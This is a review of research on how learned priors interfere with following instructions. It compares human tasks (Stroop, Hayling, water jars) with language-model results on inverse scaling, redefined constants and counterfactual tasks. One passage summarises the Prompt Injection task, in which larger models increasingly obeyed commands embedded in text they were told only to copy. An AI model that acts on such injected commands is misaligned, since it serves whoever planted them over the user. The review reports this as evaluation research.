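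The network cannot interpret an instruction. It starts with the right task unit switched on, which assumes that some other process has already interpreted the request. The model therefore explains why a habit slows people who know exactly what to do, but not how they come to know it or why they sometimes lose track of it.

A more recent model, described in *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2025), casts some doubt on whether task units are needed. It linked a map of colours to a map of words without explicit top-down control, and conflicting words still slowed its responses. But it named the colour correctly on only 83.0% of incongruent items, far below the accuracy of healthy adults. Its accuracy was only 87.5% even with no word present, so conflict did not cause most of its errors.

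### How people adjust to conflict

*Executive control* is the ability to keep to a goal and hold back responses that conflict with it. In the model of Cohen and colleagues, the strength of the task unit represents this ability, and the experimenter sets that strength. In 2001, Botvinick and colleagues added *conflict monitoring*, a mechanism that sets it automatically. The mechanism measures how strongly rival responses are active at the same time and, when conflict is high, strengthens the task unit for the items that follow.

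Brain imaging partly supports this idea. The anterior cingulate, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is usually more active on incongruent items than on control items. However, MacLeod and MacDonald point out that in the studies that allowed the comparison, it was also more active on congruent items, where the word and the colour call for the same response, than on control items. They suggest that the region helps keep attention on the colour, whether or not the responses conflict.

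People cope better with conflict when it is common, as conflict monitoring theory predicts. The gap between congruent and incongruent items shrinks as the share of incongruent items rises. Spinelli (2024) describes two possible explanations. People may focus on the colour in advance because they expect conflict, or they may increase their focus only once a distracting word appears.

A rival explanation involves no change in attention. If three quarters of the items are congruent, the word "red" is usually in red ink, so people can learn to predict the colour from the word. This speeds up their responses to congruent items and misleads them on the rest. In a mostly incongruent list, predicting the colour this way no longer favours congruent items. Psychologists still disagree about how much of the effect comes from such learning.

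Rare conflict also produces more errors, at least in some people. In 2003, Kane and Engle compared people with high and low scores on tests of working memory. When most items were congruent, the low scorers more often read the word aloud instead of naming its colour. This difference largely disappeared when every item was incongruent. Kane and Engle attributed the errors to *goal neglect*, in which people can state the instruction but fail to keep it active. On their account, people get no reminder of the instruction during a run of congruent items, because reading the word also produces the right answer.

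### Tasks closer to the failures of language models

The Hayling test resembles Memo Trap, where models fail on the ending of a phrase, more closely than Stroop's colour-naming task does. Burgess and Shallice introduced it in 1996 for patients with brain damage. An examiner reads out sentences without their last word, such as "The captain wanted to stay with the sinking". For the first 15 sentences, the person supplies a sensible ending ("ship"). For the other 15, the person must give a word unconnected to the sentence, such as "banana". The examiner records the time taken and the errors, and counts the ordinary ending as a worse error than a loosely related word.

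Healthy adults take longer in the second part and rarely give the ordinary ending. Many find a strategy, such as naming objects in the room, so they can prepare a word before the sentence ends. Patients with frontal lobe damage make more errors and use such strategies less. Robinson and colleagues confirmed this in 2015 with 60 patients with frontal damage, 30 with damage further back and 40 healthy people. They found that errors in the second part were specific to frontal damage, but slow responses were not.

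The Hayling test is harder than Memo Trap in one way, because the person has to invent a word, while Memo Trap supplies it. A model that writes "fonder" when asked for "heavy" fails at a task that most healthy adults would find easier than the Hayling test. This comparison is informal, because the two tests use different sentences and scoring.

Young children have trouble with a simpler task, the day–night task, in which they must say "day" to a picture of the moon and "night" to a picture of the sun. In 1994, Gerstadt, Hong and Diamond gave 16 such cards to 160 children aged three and a half to seven. The youngest got roughly 70% right, and the oldest around 90%. Children under five often began well, so they had understood the rule, but then slipped back into the usual names. Even the youngest children in another group did well when they had to say "day" to one abstract pattern and "night"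 to another, so remembering two arbitrary rules was not the main difficulty.

In 2002, Diamond, Kirkham and Amso studied why young children find it hard to say "night" to a picture of the sun and "day" to a picture of the moon. They tested 96 children aged four and four and a half. Replacing the two rules with one, "say the opposite", did not help. Children did much better when they had to say "dog" and "pig" to the same cards. They also improved when the experimenter sang a short rhyme between showing the card and letting them answer. The difficulty seems to lie in holding back a specific word that is closely related to the correct answer, and this seems to become easier if the child has to wait.

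Many healthy adults miss a shortcut in the water-jar problems that Luchins published in 1942. The task is to measure out a given amount of water using three jars of different sizes. With jars of 21, 127 and 3 units and a target of 100, the solution is to fill the second jar, then pour off enough to fill the first jar once and the third jar twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3). After five problems with this solution, participants received problems that also had a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the long method works, but so does 23 − 3.

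In one widely cited set of results on water-jar problems, 83% of people who had practised a long method used it on the first two problems that also had a shortcut, compared with fewer than 1% of a group without the practice. The next problem, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, could be solved only by the short method. In the practised group, 64% failed to solve it, against 5% of the comparison group. Luchins also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the problems with a shortcut, and more than half of them then found it.

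Luchins did not tell participants to avoid the long method, and it gave a correct answer on most of these problems, so using it was inefficient rather than disobedient. The habit caused failure only on the 28–76–3 problem. It was also minutes old, whereas reading takes years to learn. People may do so much better on the Stroop task because the instruction names the response to avoid and every incongruent item reminds them to avoid it. Luchins's participants had no reason to suspect that their method was no longer the best.

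### Is every conflict with a word a Stroop effect?

Psychologists often call the day–night task "Stroop-like", and they have long used the name "Stroop" for variants that present the word and the colour separately. Curtis, De Wit and Kinoshita (2026) argue in *The primed Stroop is not a Stroop task* that one common variant should not be called a Stroop task. In the standard task, people see "green" in red letters, whereas in the *primed* task they first see "green" in a neutral colour and then a row of red Xs. The instruction and the conflicting word are the same, and only the timing differs.

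The researchers compared the two tasks using *delta plots*. They sorted each person's response times from fastest to slowest, divided them into equal groups and calculated the interference in each group. This shows whether interference is the same for all responses or grows as responses get slower, which an average would hide.

Suppose a person answers a neutral item in 500 milliseconds on a fast trial and 800 on a slow one. If a conflicting word cuts the rate at which evidence for the colour builds up by a fifth, the times rise to 625 and 1,000 milliseconds, so interference is 125 milliseconds on the fast trial and 200 on the slow one. If the word only delays the start of the build-up by 40 milliseconds, interference is 40 milliseconds on both trials, and a plot of interference against response time is flat.

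In *Evidence accumulation in the integrated and primed Stroop tasks*, Kinoshita, de Wit and colleagues (2017) found a rising plot for the standard task and a flat one for the primed task. The standard task mostly produced interference from incongruent words, while the primed task mostly produced a benefit from congruent ones. In 2026, Curtis and colleagues mixed both kinds of item at random, with the word appearing 550 milliseconds before the colour in one experiment and 250 in the other. At both intervals, interference was large and rising in the standard task, and smaller and constant in the primed task.

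The proposed explanation is that people cannot easily ignore a word that belongs to the same object as the colour. While they look at the colour, the word keeps adding evidence against the right answer. A word that disappears before the colour appears can only shift the starting point of the decision. On this account, the primed task uses a qualitatively different mechanism, and its result is "not a Stroop effect".

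The difference between the plots is well supported because it appeared in both studies, though the same laboratory ran them. The mechanism behind it is less certain, since Kinoshita and colleagues note that a head start and a lower threshold for responding produce plots that look the same. The standard Stroop effect may also involve more than one kind of conflict. Martinon, Ferrand and colleagues, in *Distributional Analyses reveal the Polymorphic Nature of the Stroop Interference Effect*, separated conflict between two responses from conflict between two meanings by assigning two colours to each key. If blue and red share a key, the word "blue" in red ink brings two colours to mind but requires only one key press. In three of four experiments, conflict between meanings appeared only in people's slower responses.

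If a gap of a quarter of a second changes the effect, a conflict between words in a sentence should not count as a Stroop effect just because a familiar word competes with an instruction. In a Hayling sentence or a Memo Trap prompt, the words that evoke the usual ending come one after another, and no single object carries both the distracting word and the right answer. The day–night task is harder to classify because one picture evokes the usual name and also signals the instructed one. Showing a model pictures of coloured words keeps the word and colour together, as Stroop's sheets did, but describing the ink colour in text separates them. "Interference" is a safer name for the drop in performance on text-only tests because it describes the measurement without claiming a mechanism.

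## Do larger models follow prior-contradicting instructions worse?

Larger language models do better on most tests. When performance on a task instead falls as model size or training computation increases, researchers call it *inverse scaling*. This could plausibly happen with prior-contradicting instructions, because a larger model learns its training text more thoroughly, including the proverbs and conventions an instruction may contradict. But a larger model is usually also better at working out what a prompt asks for, so the net effect could go either way.

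### The Inverse Scaling Prize

In 2022, McKenzie and colleagues set up the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 submissions over two rounds and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no first or second prizes, largely because no entry made a strong enough case that the failure would matter in real use.

Entrants had to plot the performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 models on their task, so they could have picked examples that happened to suit GPT-3's quirks. To guard against this, the organisers also ran the entries on models that entrants could not use: Gopher and Chinchilla from DeepMind, and several unreleased series from Anthropic. The models dated mostly from 2020 to 2022, and training each one took between about 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. Most had only been pretrained, but a few series had also been instruction-tuned. Results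 for Google's PaLM and OpenAI's GPT-4 arrived after the contest closed.

The contest selected tasks for showing inverse scaling, so the 11 winners are little evidence of how common it is. They do show that it occurs in models from more than one developer.

All but one of the winning tasks scored the model by comparing the probabilities it gave to fixed answers, usually two, and taking the more probable one as its choice, without having it write an answer. If the correct answer is "heavy" and a model gives it a probability of 0.02 but gives "fonder" 0.06, the model fails the item, even if it would most likely have written neither word. An item with two answers counts as correct when the log-probability margin, the correct answer's log-probability minus the other's, is positive.

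Under this scoring, a model that cannot do the task should score near 50%, so a score far below that suggests that it is biased towards the wrong answer. This partly makes up for the lack of neutral items in these tasks.

### Copying errors, changing quotations and redefining symbols

In Resisting Correction, the prompt is "Repeat the input", followed by two examples of a sentence and its exact copy. The sentence to be copied contains an oddity, such as "prios" for "priors", and the model has to choose between the two spellings. Small models usually copied the error, and larger ones corrected it more often. In several model series, accuracy recovered somewhat at the largest sizes, but Chinchilla was the only series whose largest model did better than its smallest.

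The small models' success is weak evidence that they followed the instruction. A model that has barely learned English spelling has little tendency to write "priors", and the two examples make copying the obvious pattern to continue. The larger models' failures may come more from a stronger tendency to write "priors" than from an inability to copy.

The decline was steeper in two series of models with further training on human preferences, one built on GPT-3 and one from Anthropic. McKenzie and colleagues found this surprising, since such training is meant to make models follow instructions. One possible reason is that people who ask for help with a text usually want its typos fixed, so the training may reward corrections. The input format may also have affected the Anthropic models' scores, though not those of the GPT-3 series, because the Anthropic models expected dialogue and the organisers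 gave them plain text.

Memo Trap, the task with "Absence makes the heart grow" and "heavy", produced the most consistent decline. In most series, each larger model did worse than the one before it. Meta's OPT and Google's PaLM improved slightly at their largest sizes, but both had started above 50% and ended below it. GPT-4 scored lower than every GPT-3 model. The main stated weakness, described earlier, is that a model might have gone on to a longer ending. McKenzie and colleagues suggest adding a full stop to both options to rule this out.

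The Redefine task gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, as in "Redefine π as 462", and then asks for its first digit. Other items tell the model to treat a sum as text. The first digit of "998+109" is then 9, not the 1 that begins the total, 1107. The largest model in every series did worse than the smallest, and accuracy in more than half of the series fell from above 50% to 50% or below. But the curves were noisy, and an error in the first release of the data affected some early results. As in Resisting Correction, the right answer often appears in the prompt, so a small model could find it by copying. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (2023) reports a similar decline in programming when a prompt swaps the names of two Python functions.

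### What the human scores show

Crowd workers checked a random sample of at least 50 items from each winning task, and on all three of these tasks their answers matched the expected ones every time. The check establishes that the expected answers were right, which the organisers wanted to verify because anyone can create inverse scaling by marking wrong answers as correct.

This check is much weaker evidence that the prior has no effect on people. The workers could use the internet, and McKenzie and colleagues report neither a time limit nor response times. The prior might slow people down without causing errors, as in the Stroop task, and this check would have missed that. The sample is also small. Getting 50 out of 50 correct is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%, though that is still far below the error rate of a model that fails more than half of the items.

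### Two results that are harder to interpret

The prompt in Pattern Match Suppression is an instruction to write a sequence that alternates between two symbols "but ending unexpectedly", followed by "A, B, A, B, A,". To follow the instruction, the model must continue with "A". Nearly every model scored close to zero, and the smallest models did slightly better, perhaps because they were worse at spotting the pattern. Scores this low left hardly any room for a decline with model size. McKenzie and colleagues concede that "unexpectedly" is vague, though the crowd workers all understood it as intended.

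On the Modus Tollens task, accuracy in most model series fell from nearly 100% in small models to nearly 0% in large ones. In one item, the premises are that if John has a pet, he has a dog, and that John has no dog. The model must judge whether the conclusion that he has no pet is correct. People often get this form of argument wrong, and a model might learn the mistake from what they write, so the drop looked like a case of models acquiring a human fallacy.

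But the correct answer to every item was "Yes", so a model could score 100% by always answering "Yes" or 0% by always answering "No", regardless of how well it reasons. The collapse could therefore be a change in response bias, which also complicates the human studies of belief bias. Including invalid arguments could have separated a bias towards "No" from bad reasoning. GPT-4 later scored nearly 100%, which is just as hard to interpret for the same reason.

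### The decline partly reverses

In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) ran the winning tasks on four sizes of PaLM. The largest had 540 billion parameters and took about five times as much computation to train as Chinchilla, the most heavily trained model in the contest. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the original prompts.

| Task | Tempting wrong answer | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B | Trend, according to Wei and colleagues |
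|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | The corrected text | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 | U-shaped |
| Memo Trap | The usual ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 | U-shaped |
| Redefine | The usual meaning | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 | Inverse |
| Pattern Match Suppression | The next symbol in the pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | Inverse |
| Modus Tollens | "No" | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 | U-shaped |
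| NeQA | The answer if the question had no "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 | U-shaped |
| Into the Unknown | A fact that repeats the prompt | 50.4 | 49.6 | 36.0 | 36.7 | Inverse |
| Sig Figs | The number rounded by decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 | U-shaped |
| Hindsight Neglect | A verdict on a bet based on its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 | U-shaped |
| Repetitive Algebra | The answer to the previous question | 22.0 | 39.9 | 44.6 | 90.6 | Positive |

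In *U-shaped scaling*, performance first falls as models get larger, then recovers. Wei and colleagues found this pattern on six of the eleven tasks. Four others still showed inverse scaling, including Prompt Injection, which the table omits because its score is not a percentage. In that task, a model is told to copy a sentence and ignore any command inside it. Across the contest's models, performance on Prompt Injection first improved with size and then got worse, probably because models that were better at following commands also followed the ones they should have ignored.

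Some of these curves are only loosely "U-shaped". McKenzie and colleagues object that on Resisting Correction, Memo Trap and NeQA, the largest PaLM model still did worse than the smallest. The same is true of Modus Tollens, so the largest model beat the smallest on only two of the six tasks. On Memo Trap, the 540-billion-parameter model still chose the familiar ending about 60% of the time. The finding matters mainly as a warning against extrapolation, because someone who had seen only the models up to 62 billion parameters would have expected performance to keep falling.

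Wei and colleagues then put one solved example before each question, drawn at random from the same task. None of the four remaining tasks still showed inverse scaling. Accuracy on Redefine stayed between 65% and 69% at every size, and the largest model's score on Pattern Match Suppression rose from 0.1% to 24.4%. But when they used the same fixed example for every question, the largest model scored only 0.2% on Pattern Match Suppression, and the trend was inverse again. McKenzie and colleagues found that even with many examples, larger versions of Gopher did worse on Redefine and larger Anthropic models did worse on Memo Trap. Most people give a model instructions without solved examples, so the results without examples are closer to ordinary use.

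### Why performance might fall and then rise

Wei and colleagues' proposed explanation is that each task contains an easier *distractor task*. In NeQA, for instance, a question asks what a beagle is not a type of, and offers "dog" and "pigeon". The distractor task is to answer as if the "not" were missing. A small model can do neither task and guesses. A medium-sized model can identify a beagle as a dog but doesn't account for the "not", so it confidently picks the wrong answer. A large model can do the real task.

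A simple calculation shows how this produces a U. Let *t* be the share of items on which a model carries out the true task. On the rest, it does the distractor task with probability *d* and otherwise guesses between two answers:

accuracy = t + (1 − t) × (1 − d) / 2

| Invented model | t | d | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Medium | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19% |
| Large | 0.7 | 0.9 | 72% |

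The small model never follows the instruction, while the medium model sometimes does. The medium model still scores 31 points lower because it no longer gets answers right by chance, as the small model does. Scores on a two-answer test can therefore fall with model size even as the ability to follow instructions improves.

Wei and colleagues call the account speculative and did not test it. Their results fit it on some tasks but not others. The smallest PaLM model scored near 50% on Memo Trap and Into the Unknown, as the account predicts, but 92.6% on Resisting Correction and 71.5% on Redefine. On the last two tasks, the smallest model uses a method that works, probably copying, rather than guessing, and a stronger prior disrupts that method in larger models.

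McKenzie and colleagues put these two tasks, along with Memo Trap and Prompt Injection, in a separate group called "strong prior". They considered future performance on such tasks harder to predict, because larger models might learn when to rely on the prompt, or further training might make memorised text dominate even more.

### Models can get worse during training

Models of different sizes can also differ in other ways, so it helps to follow a single model as it learns. Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, did this with Pythia, a series of eight pretrained models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. They used copies that the developers had saved during pretraining to test each model at eight points, from 4 billion tokens to the full 300 billion.

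On Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression, accuracy fell as training went on, and it fell faster in the larger models. Both results would be expected if the cause is increasingly well-learned text. Earlier work cited by McKenzie and colleagues is consistent with this. It found that in one set of models, a tenfold increase in size led to memorisation of roughly 19% more of the training data.

On Resisting Correction, by contrast, larger models and longer training generally improved performance, and only the 12-billion-parameter model got worse late in training. On Redefine, only the two largest models declined. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar pattern in Anthropic's pretrained series, where only the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, began to decline on Resisting Correction. Michaelov and Bergen suggest that the decline may begin at different model sizes and amounts of training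 for different tasks. A drop in one or two models could also be peculiar to those models, and Michaelov and Bergen note that only tests of larger models could settle the question.

More training on ordinary text can make a model worse at something it could already do, so Michaelov and Bergen advise users to retest the model after each update.

### Physical constants with new values

*Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) later applied the idea behind Redefine to instruction-tuned chat models. The researchers gave new values to 15 constants, including π and the speed of light, and tested 19 models released up to early 2025. Some prompts assigned a number, such as −10 for π, and others swapped one constant for another, such as Planck's constant for π. The questions ranged from naming the constant's first digit to solving problems with several steps. The researchers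 counted an answer as *anchored* if it would have been right under the usual value.

The next table covers the hardest questions with the more extreme swaps. Each figure is a count out of 15, and the first results column shows how many questions the model got right with the usual values.

| Model | Right with usual values | Anchored, free answer | Anchored, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 8 | 3 | 3 |
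| Llama 70B | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Llama 405B | 11 | 8 | 14 |
| Mistral 7B | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Mistral Large (123B) | 8 | 11 | 10 |

Larger models returned to the memorised value more often, especially when it was one of the options. With 15 constants, a rise from 3 to 8 could be due to chance, but a rise from 3 to 14 almost certainly is not.

On easier questions the pattern was weaker or absent. When the prompt assigned an unrealistic number to a constant and asked for something like its first digit, the three Llama models gave 0, 1 and 0 anchored answers, from smallest to largest. Mistral 7B and Mistral Large gave 5 each. On these questions, which most resemble the original Redefine task, Llama 405B and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, never fell back on the memorised value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did fall back on memorised values in 6 of the 15 hardest questions with swapped constants,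 and letting it reason at length made little difference.

Stringli and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes less flexible with scale, but part of the trend comes from differences in ability. A model that cannot solve a problem with the real constants cannot produce the memorised answer either, so weak models have fewer chances to anchor. A rough correction is to divide the number of anchored free answers by the number of problems each model could solve with the usual values. The Llama figures still rise with size, from 38% to 42% to 73%, but the figure for Mistral 7B is already 80%. Refusals also reduce anchoring in small models. On average across the different questions and redefinitions, they made up 56% of the completely wrong free answers from Llama 8B and 1% of those from Llama 405B. Larger models also gave more correct answers under the new values, so anchoring and compliance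 can both increase with scale.

The instructed answer to the hardest questions is also not always clear. One prompt redefines π as Planck's constant and then asks for the Earth's surface area, and the expected answer is roughly the surface area of an atom. A model that gives the Earth's real area may be repeating what it memorised, or it may reasonably take the question to be about the actual planet, whose size does not depend on the definition of π. More knowledgeable models might well favour the second reading. Stringli and colleagues tested no people and relied on the perfect human agreement from the Inverse Scaling Prize. That figure came from questions like the first digit of π, so it is weak evidence of how people would answer this one.

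### Which tasks still trip current models?

For models of 2026, the closest evidence comes from related tests. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares nine models on well-known riddles and on altered versions where the familiar solution is wrong. It measures memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of an original riddle and checking how closely the model's continuation matches the rest. For each standard deviation increase in memorisation, the odds of solving the original rose by 43%, and the odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%. That fall would lower a model's accuracy on altered riddles from 80% to about 75%. Because the analysis controlled for overall differences between models, it links the errors to how well a model knows a particular riddle, not to the model's size.

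Larger size now seems to help, at least on simple instructions. Among the Qwen3.5 models of 2026 discussed earlier, the 27-billion-parameter model followed an instruction to choose a wrong option far more reliably than the smallest model. This is the opposite of inverse scaling, although the instruction resembles NeQA's more than Memo Trap's.

Of the original tasks, Memo Trap has the longest record of failures. GPT-4 failed it in 2023, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed it when Lou and colleagues tested that model for their 2026 paper. GPT-4 already did well on Into the Unknown, Hindsight Neglect and Repetitive Algebra. The best models of early 2025 no longer failed when asked for the first digit of a redefined constant, but they did fail on calculations with swapped constants. Models still made errors on altered riddles in mid-2026. All of these results predate the strongest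 models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models would still fail on a changed proverb.

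## Can models do familiar tasks under changed rules?

A *counterfactual task* changes the rule behind a whole procedure that a model knows well, such as addition or chess, rather than the meaning of one symbol, such as π. A model that has learned the procedure in a general form should do about as well under the new rule as under the usual one, while a model that has mostly learned the usual questions and their answers should do much worse under the new rule.

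### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, compared 11 familiar tasks with versions under changed rules. One task is adding two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8, so that "10" stands for nine. Take 27 + 62:

- Right column: 7 + 2 is nine, or 10 in base 9. Write 0 and carry 1.
- Left column: 2 + 6 + 1 is nine again, so write 10.
- The answer is 100.

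In base 9, 27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 in base 10, and 62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. So 27 + 62 is 81 in base 10, which is 9 × 9 and is written as 100 in base 9. The learned expectation is 89, the base-10 answer, even though base 9 has no digit 9. Some sums create no such conflict. For example, 23 + 14 is a congruent item because the answer is 37 in both bases.

A model might fail because it has not understood the new rule. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, an easier question whose answer also depends on the rule. For addition, they asked which number comes after a given one. The number after 18, for example, is 20 in base 9 but 19 in base 10. GPT-4 answered 90% of these questions correctly in base 9 but got only 23.4% of the base-9 sums right, compared with 100% in base 10. Prompting it to think step by step raised its score on the base-9 sums to 38.6%.

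The table shows some of the results for GPT-4, in its version of March 2023, with the step-by-step prompt.

| Task | Changed rule | Correct, usual rule | Correct, changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Work out what a program returns | List positions start at 1, not 0 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Give the coordinates of objects | Compass directions turned by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |
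| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops start in each other's places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One of the four matching rules inverted | 100% | 61.0% | 96.0% |
| Name a note in a famous melody | A different key | 64.3% | 44.9% | 94.3% |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | A different word order | 76.0% | 66–70% | 95–100% |

On the chess task, where guessing would give 50%, GPT-4 showed almost no ability to apply the new starting position, even though it could always say where the pieces stood. The three other models, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and PaLM 2, got fewer than 10% of the base-9 sums right, but they also did worse on the comprehension check, at 48% to 77%, so misunderstanding may explain some of their errors.

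The changed version of a task can also be harder in itself. For example, a musician naming a note in a new key may recall it in the usual key and then shift it, which takes an extra step. Base 8 and base 9 allow a fairer comparison because their arithmetic is about equally hard, but base 8 is more common in the text that models learn from. When GPT-4 answered directly, it got 82.3% of the sums right in base 8 and 23.4% in base 9. Familiarity with the rule probably accounts for much of this gap.

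Some of the errors may still be carrying mistakes rather than base-10 answers. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 rose from 38.6% to 88.4%, though Wu and colleagues stress that the gains were levelling off before the gap with base 10 had closed. The size of the gain still suggests that GPT-4 could do most of these sums but often didn't when given only the instruction. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better under the usual rules generally did better under the changed ones, which points to some general skill alongside the memorised answers.

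Wu and colleagues did not test people. They suggest that people might also do worse under unfamiliar rules when time is short, but would be able to do the tasks if they had enough time to reason and revise.

### Swapped function names

In the programming language Python, the function `len` gives the length of its input and `print` displays its input. A programmer can swap the two names with a single line, `len, print = print, len`. After that line, `print(x)` gives the length of x. In *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, Miceli-Barone and colleagues used such swaps to test whether models follow a new definition. They took 1,000 functions from public code and put a swap before each one. They then compared the probability that models assigned to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, with the probability assigned to the same code with the names exchanged. Python's rules determine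 which version is correct, so this test avoids the ambiguity of asking for the Earth's surface area under a new value of π.

Every model gave the wrong code a higher probability than the correct code every time. Accuracy was therefore zero for models of every size, so the decline with size mentioned earlier could appear only in the probabilities. Larger GPT-3 and OPT models favoured the wrong code more strongly, while most models trained specifically on code showed no clear trend.

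The researchers also showed both versions to chat models from 2023 and asked which was correct. Anthropic's models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time. These scores are far below the 50% expected from guessing, so they are stronger evidence than low accuracy in base 9 that models favor the usual version. The models may favor the usual code partly because they memorized the exact programs, since the functions came from popular public projects that could have been in their training data. Miceli-Barone and colleagues did not test programmers, so it is unknown how often people would overlook the swap.

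### When the rule stays the same but the answer is improbable

Researchers can also separate the effect of the prior from the difficulty of a new rule by keeping the rule fixed and varying only how probable the correct answer is as text. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reverse lists of words. It was right 97% of the time when the reversed list made a probable sentence and 53% of the time when it did not. On a simple cipher, its accuracy was 51% for probable messages and 13% for improbable ones.

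In some individual errors, the model replaced the correct answer with more common text. GPT-4 correctly counted 30 letters in one string, but also answered 30 for a string of 29. The number 30 appears much more often in ordinary text than 29. When asked to swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it, GPT-4 did so correctly if the result was a normal sentence. Given a jumble of words, it changed "few" to "flew" and rearranged the rest into something closer to English.

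The input's probability affected accuracy less than the output's did. When GPT-4 had to encode sentences in a cipher, so that the output was gibberish whether the sentence was probable or not, it got 21% of probable sentences right and 11% of improbable ones.

McCoy and colleagues' follow-up tested the September 2024 preview version of o1 and found that its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. In initial tests, the model seemed to handle rare versions of tasks as well as common ones. For example, it sorted words about equally well into alphabetical and reverse alphabetical order. But when the researchers made sorting harder by using only words that began with "i", it did substantially worse in reverse order.

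o1 also formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but its hidden reasoning used far more tokens for the second letters. Token counts can thus reveal extra difficulty that accuracy scores don't, much as response times do for people. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could affect a reasoning model twice, once as it writes each step and again if it favours lines of reasoning that lead to plausible answers.

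### The dispute over shuffled alphabets

A *letter-string analogy* shows one string changing, such as "a b c d" to "a b c e", and asks for the same change to another, such as "i j k l". Most people answer "i j k m". In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems, and concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, objected that GPT-3 might be reciting material from its training. They made the problems less familiar by shuffling the alphabet and using larger steps between letters.

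One shuffled alphabet includes the stretch "b f z t n" and ends in "p d i c s e". If "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", then "p d i c" should become "p d i s", because n comes after t and s comes after c in this alphabet. A solver who mistakenly used the ordinary alphabet would put d after c and answer "p d i d".

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) gave letter-string problems to more than 250 people and three GPT models. Some alphabets had between 2 and 20 letters out of place, and others consisted of symbols. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models' accuracy fell sharply when the alphabet was changed, especially to symbols. The letter-string figures below average over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one. They also used *digit matrices*, grids of numbers that follow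 a pattern and have one empty cell, which is at the bottom right in the usual version.

| Problem | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, simplest kind | 75.4% | 35.0% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings with one added complication | 35.8% | 17.5% | 27.1% |
| Digit matrix, last cell empty | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrix, random cell empty | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |
| Digit matrix, symbols in place of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |

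In their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) argued that a shuffled alphabet tests counting as well as analogy. To see that one letter lies two places after another, a solver has to find both in an unfamiliar list. GPT-4 correctly identified the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time, and it solved 21.7% of the analogies. A version that could write and run code did about as well as people, but it solved only 22.5% when the researchers told it not to run code. Reasoning step by step without code helped GPT-4 somewhat, but it still did worse than people.

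In the preprint of this reply, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) give an example that supports the counting explanation. On one type of problem with steps of two, GPT-4 assumed in nine of ten cases that the step was one, without using code to measure it, and got all nine wrong. In the tenth case it used code and was right.

Lewis and Mitchell answer that a solver only needs to know which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter and p the twenty-first. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly 100% of the time and the previous one 97% of the time, even for letters out of their usual places. Their objection is good for problems with steps of one but weaker for steps of two, where a solver does have to measure a distance.

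GPT-4's drop in accuracy on the digit matrices is harder to explain by counting errors. Moving the empty cell doesn't require the solver to search a shuffled list, and GPT-4 correctly located the empty cell in all nine test cases. Its accuracy still fell by 33 points, while people's rose slightly. Counting errors therefore probably explain much of GPT-4's trouble with shuffled alphabets, but not its general sensitivity to unfamiliar versions of problems. A model that miscounts in the new alphabet has not reverted to the old one, so those errors need not come from learned expectations.

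Most models from 2026 do much better. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) tested five models from that year on the shuffled-alphabet problems from the reply by Webb and colleagues. The next table shows results for steps of two. The human figure comes from the 97 people Webb and colleagues tested, and the GPT-4 figure comes from the error counts in their preprint.

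| Solver | Correct, steps of two |
|---|---|
| People | 51.5% |
| GPT-4 with code (2024) | 50.0% (30 of 60) |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 29.5% |

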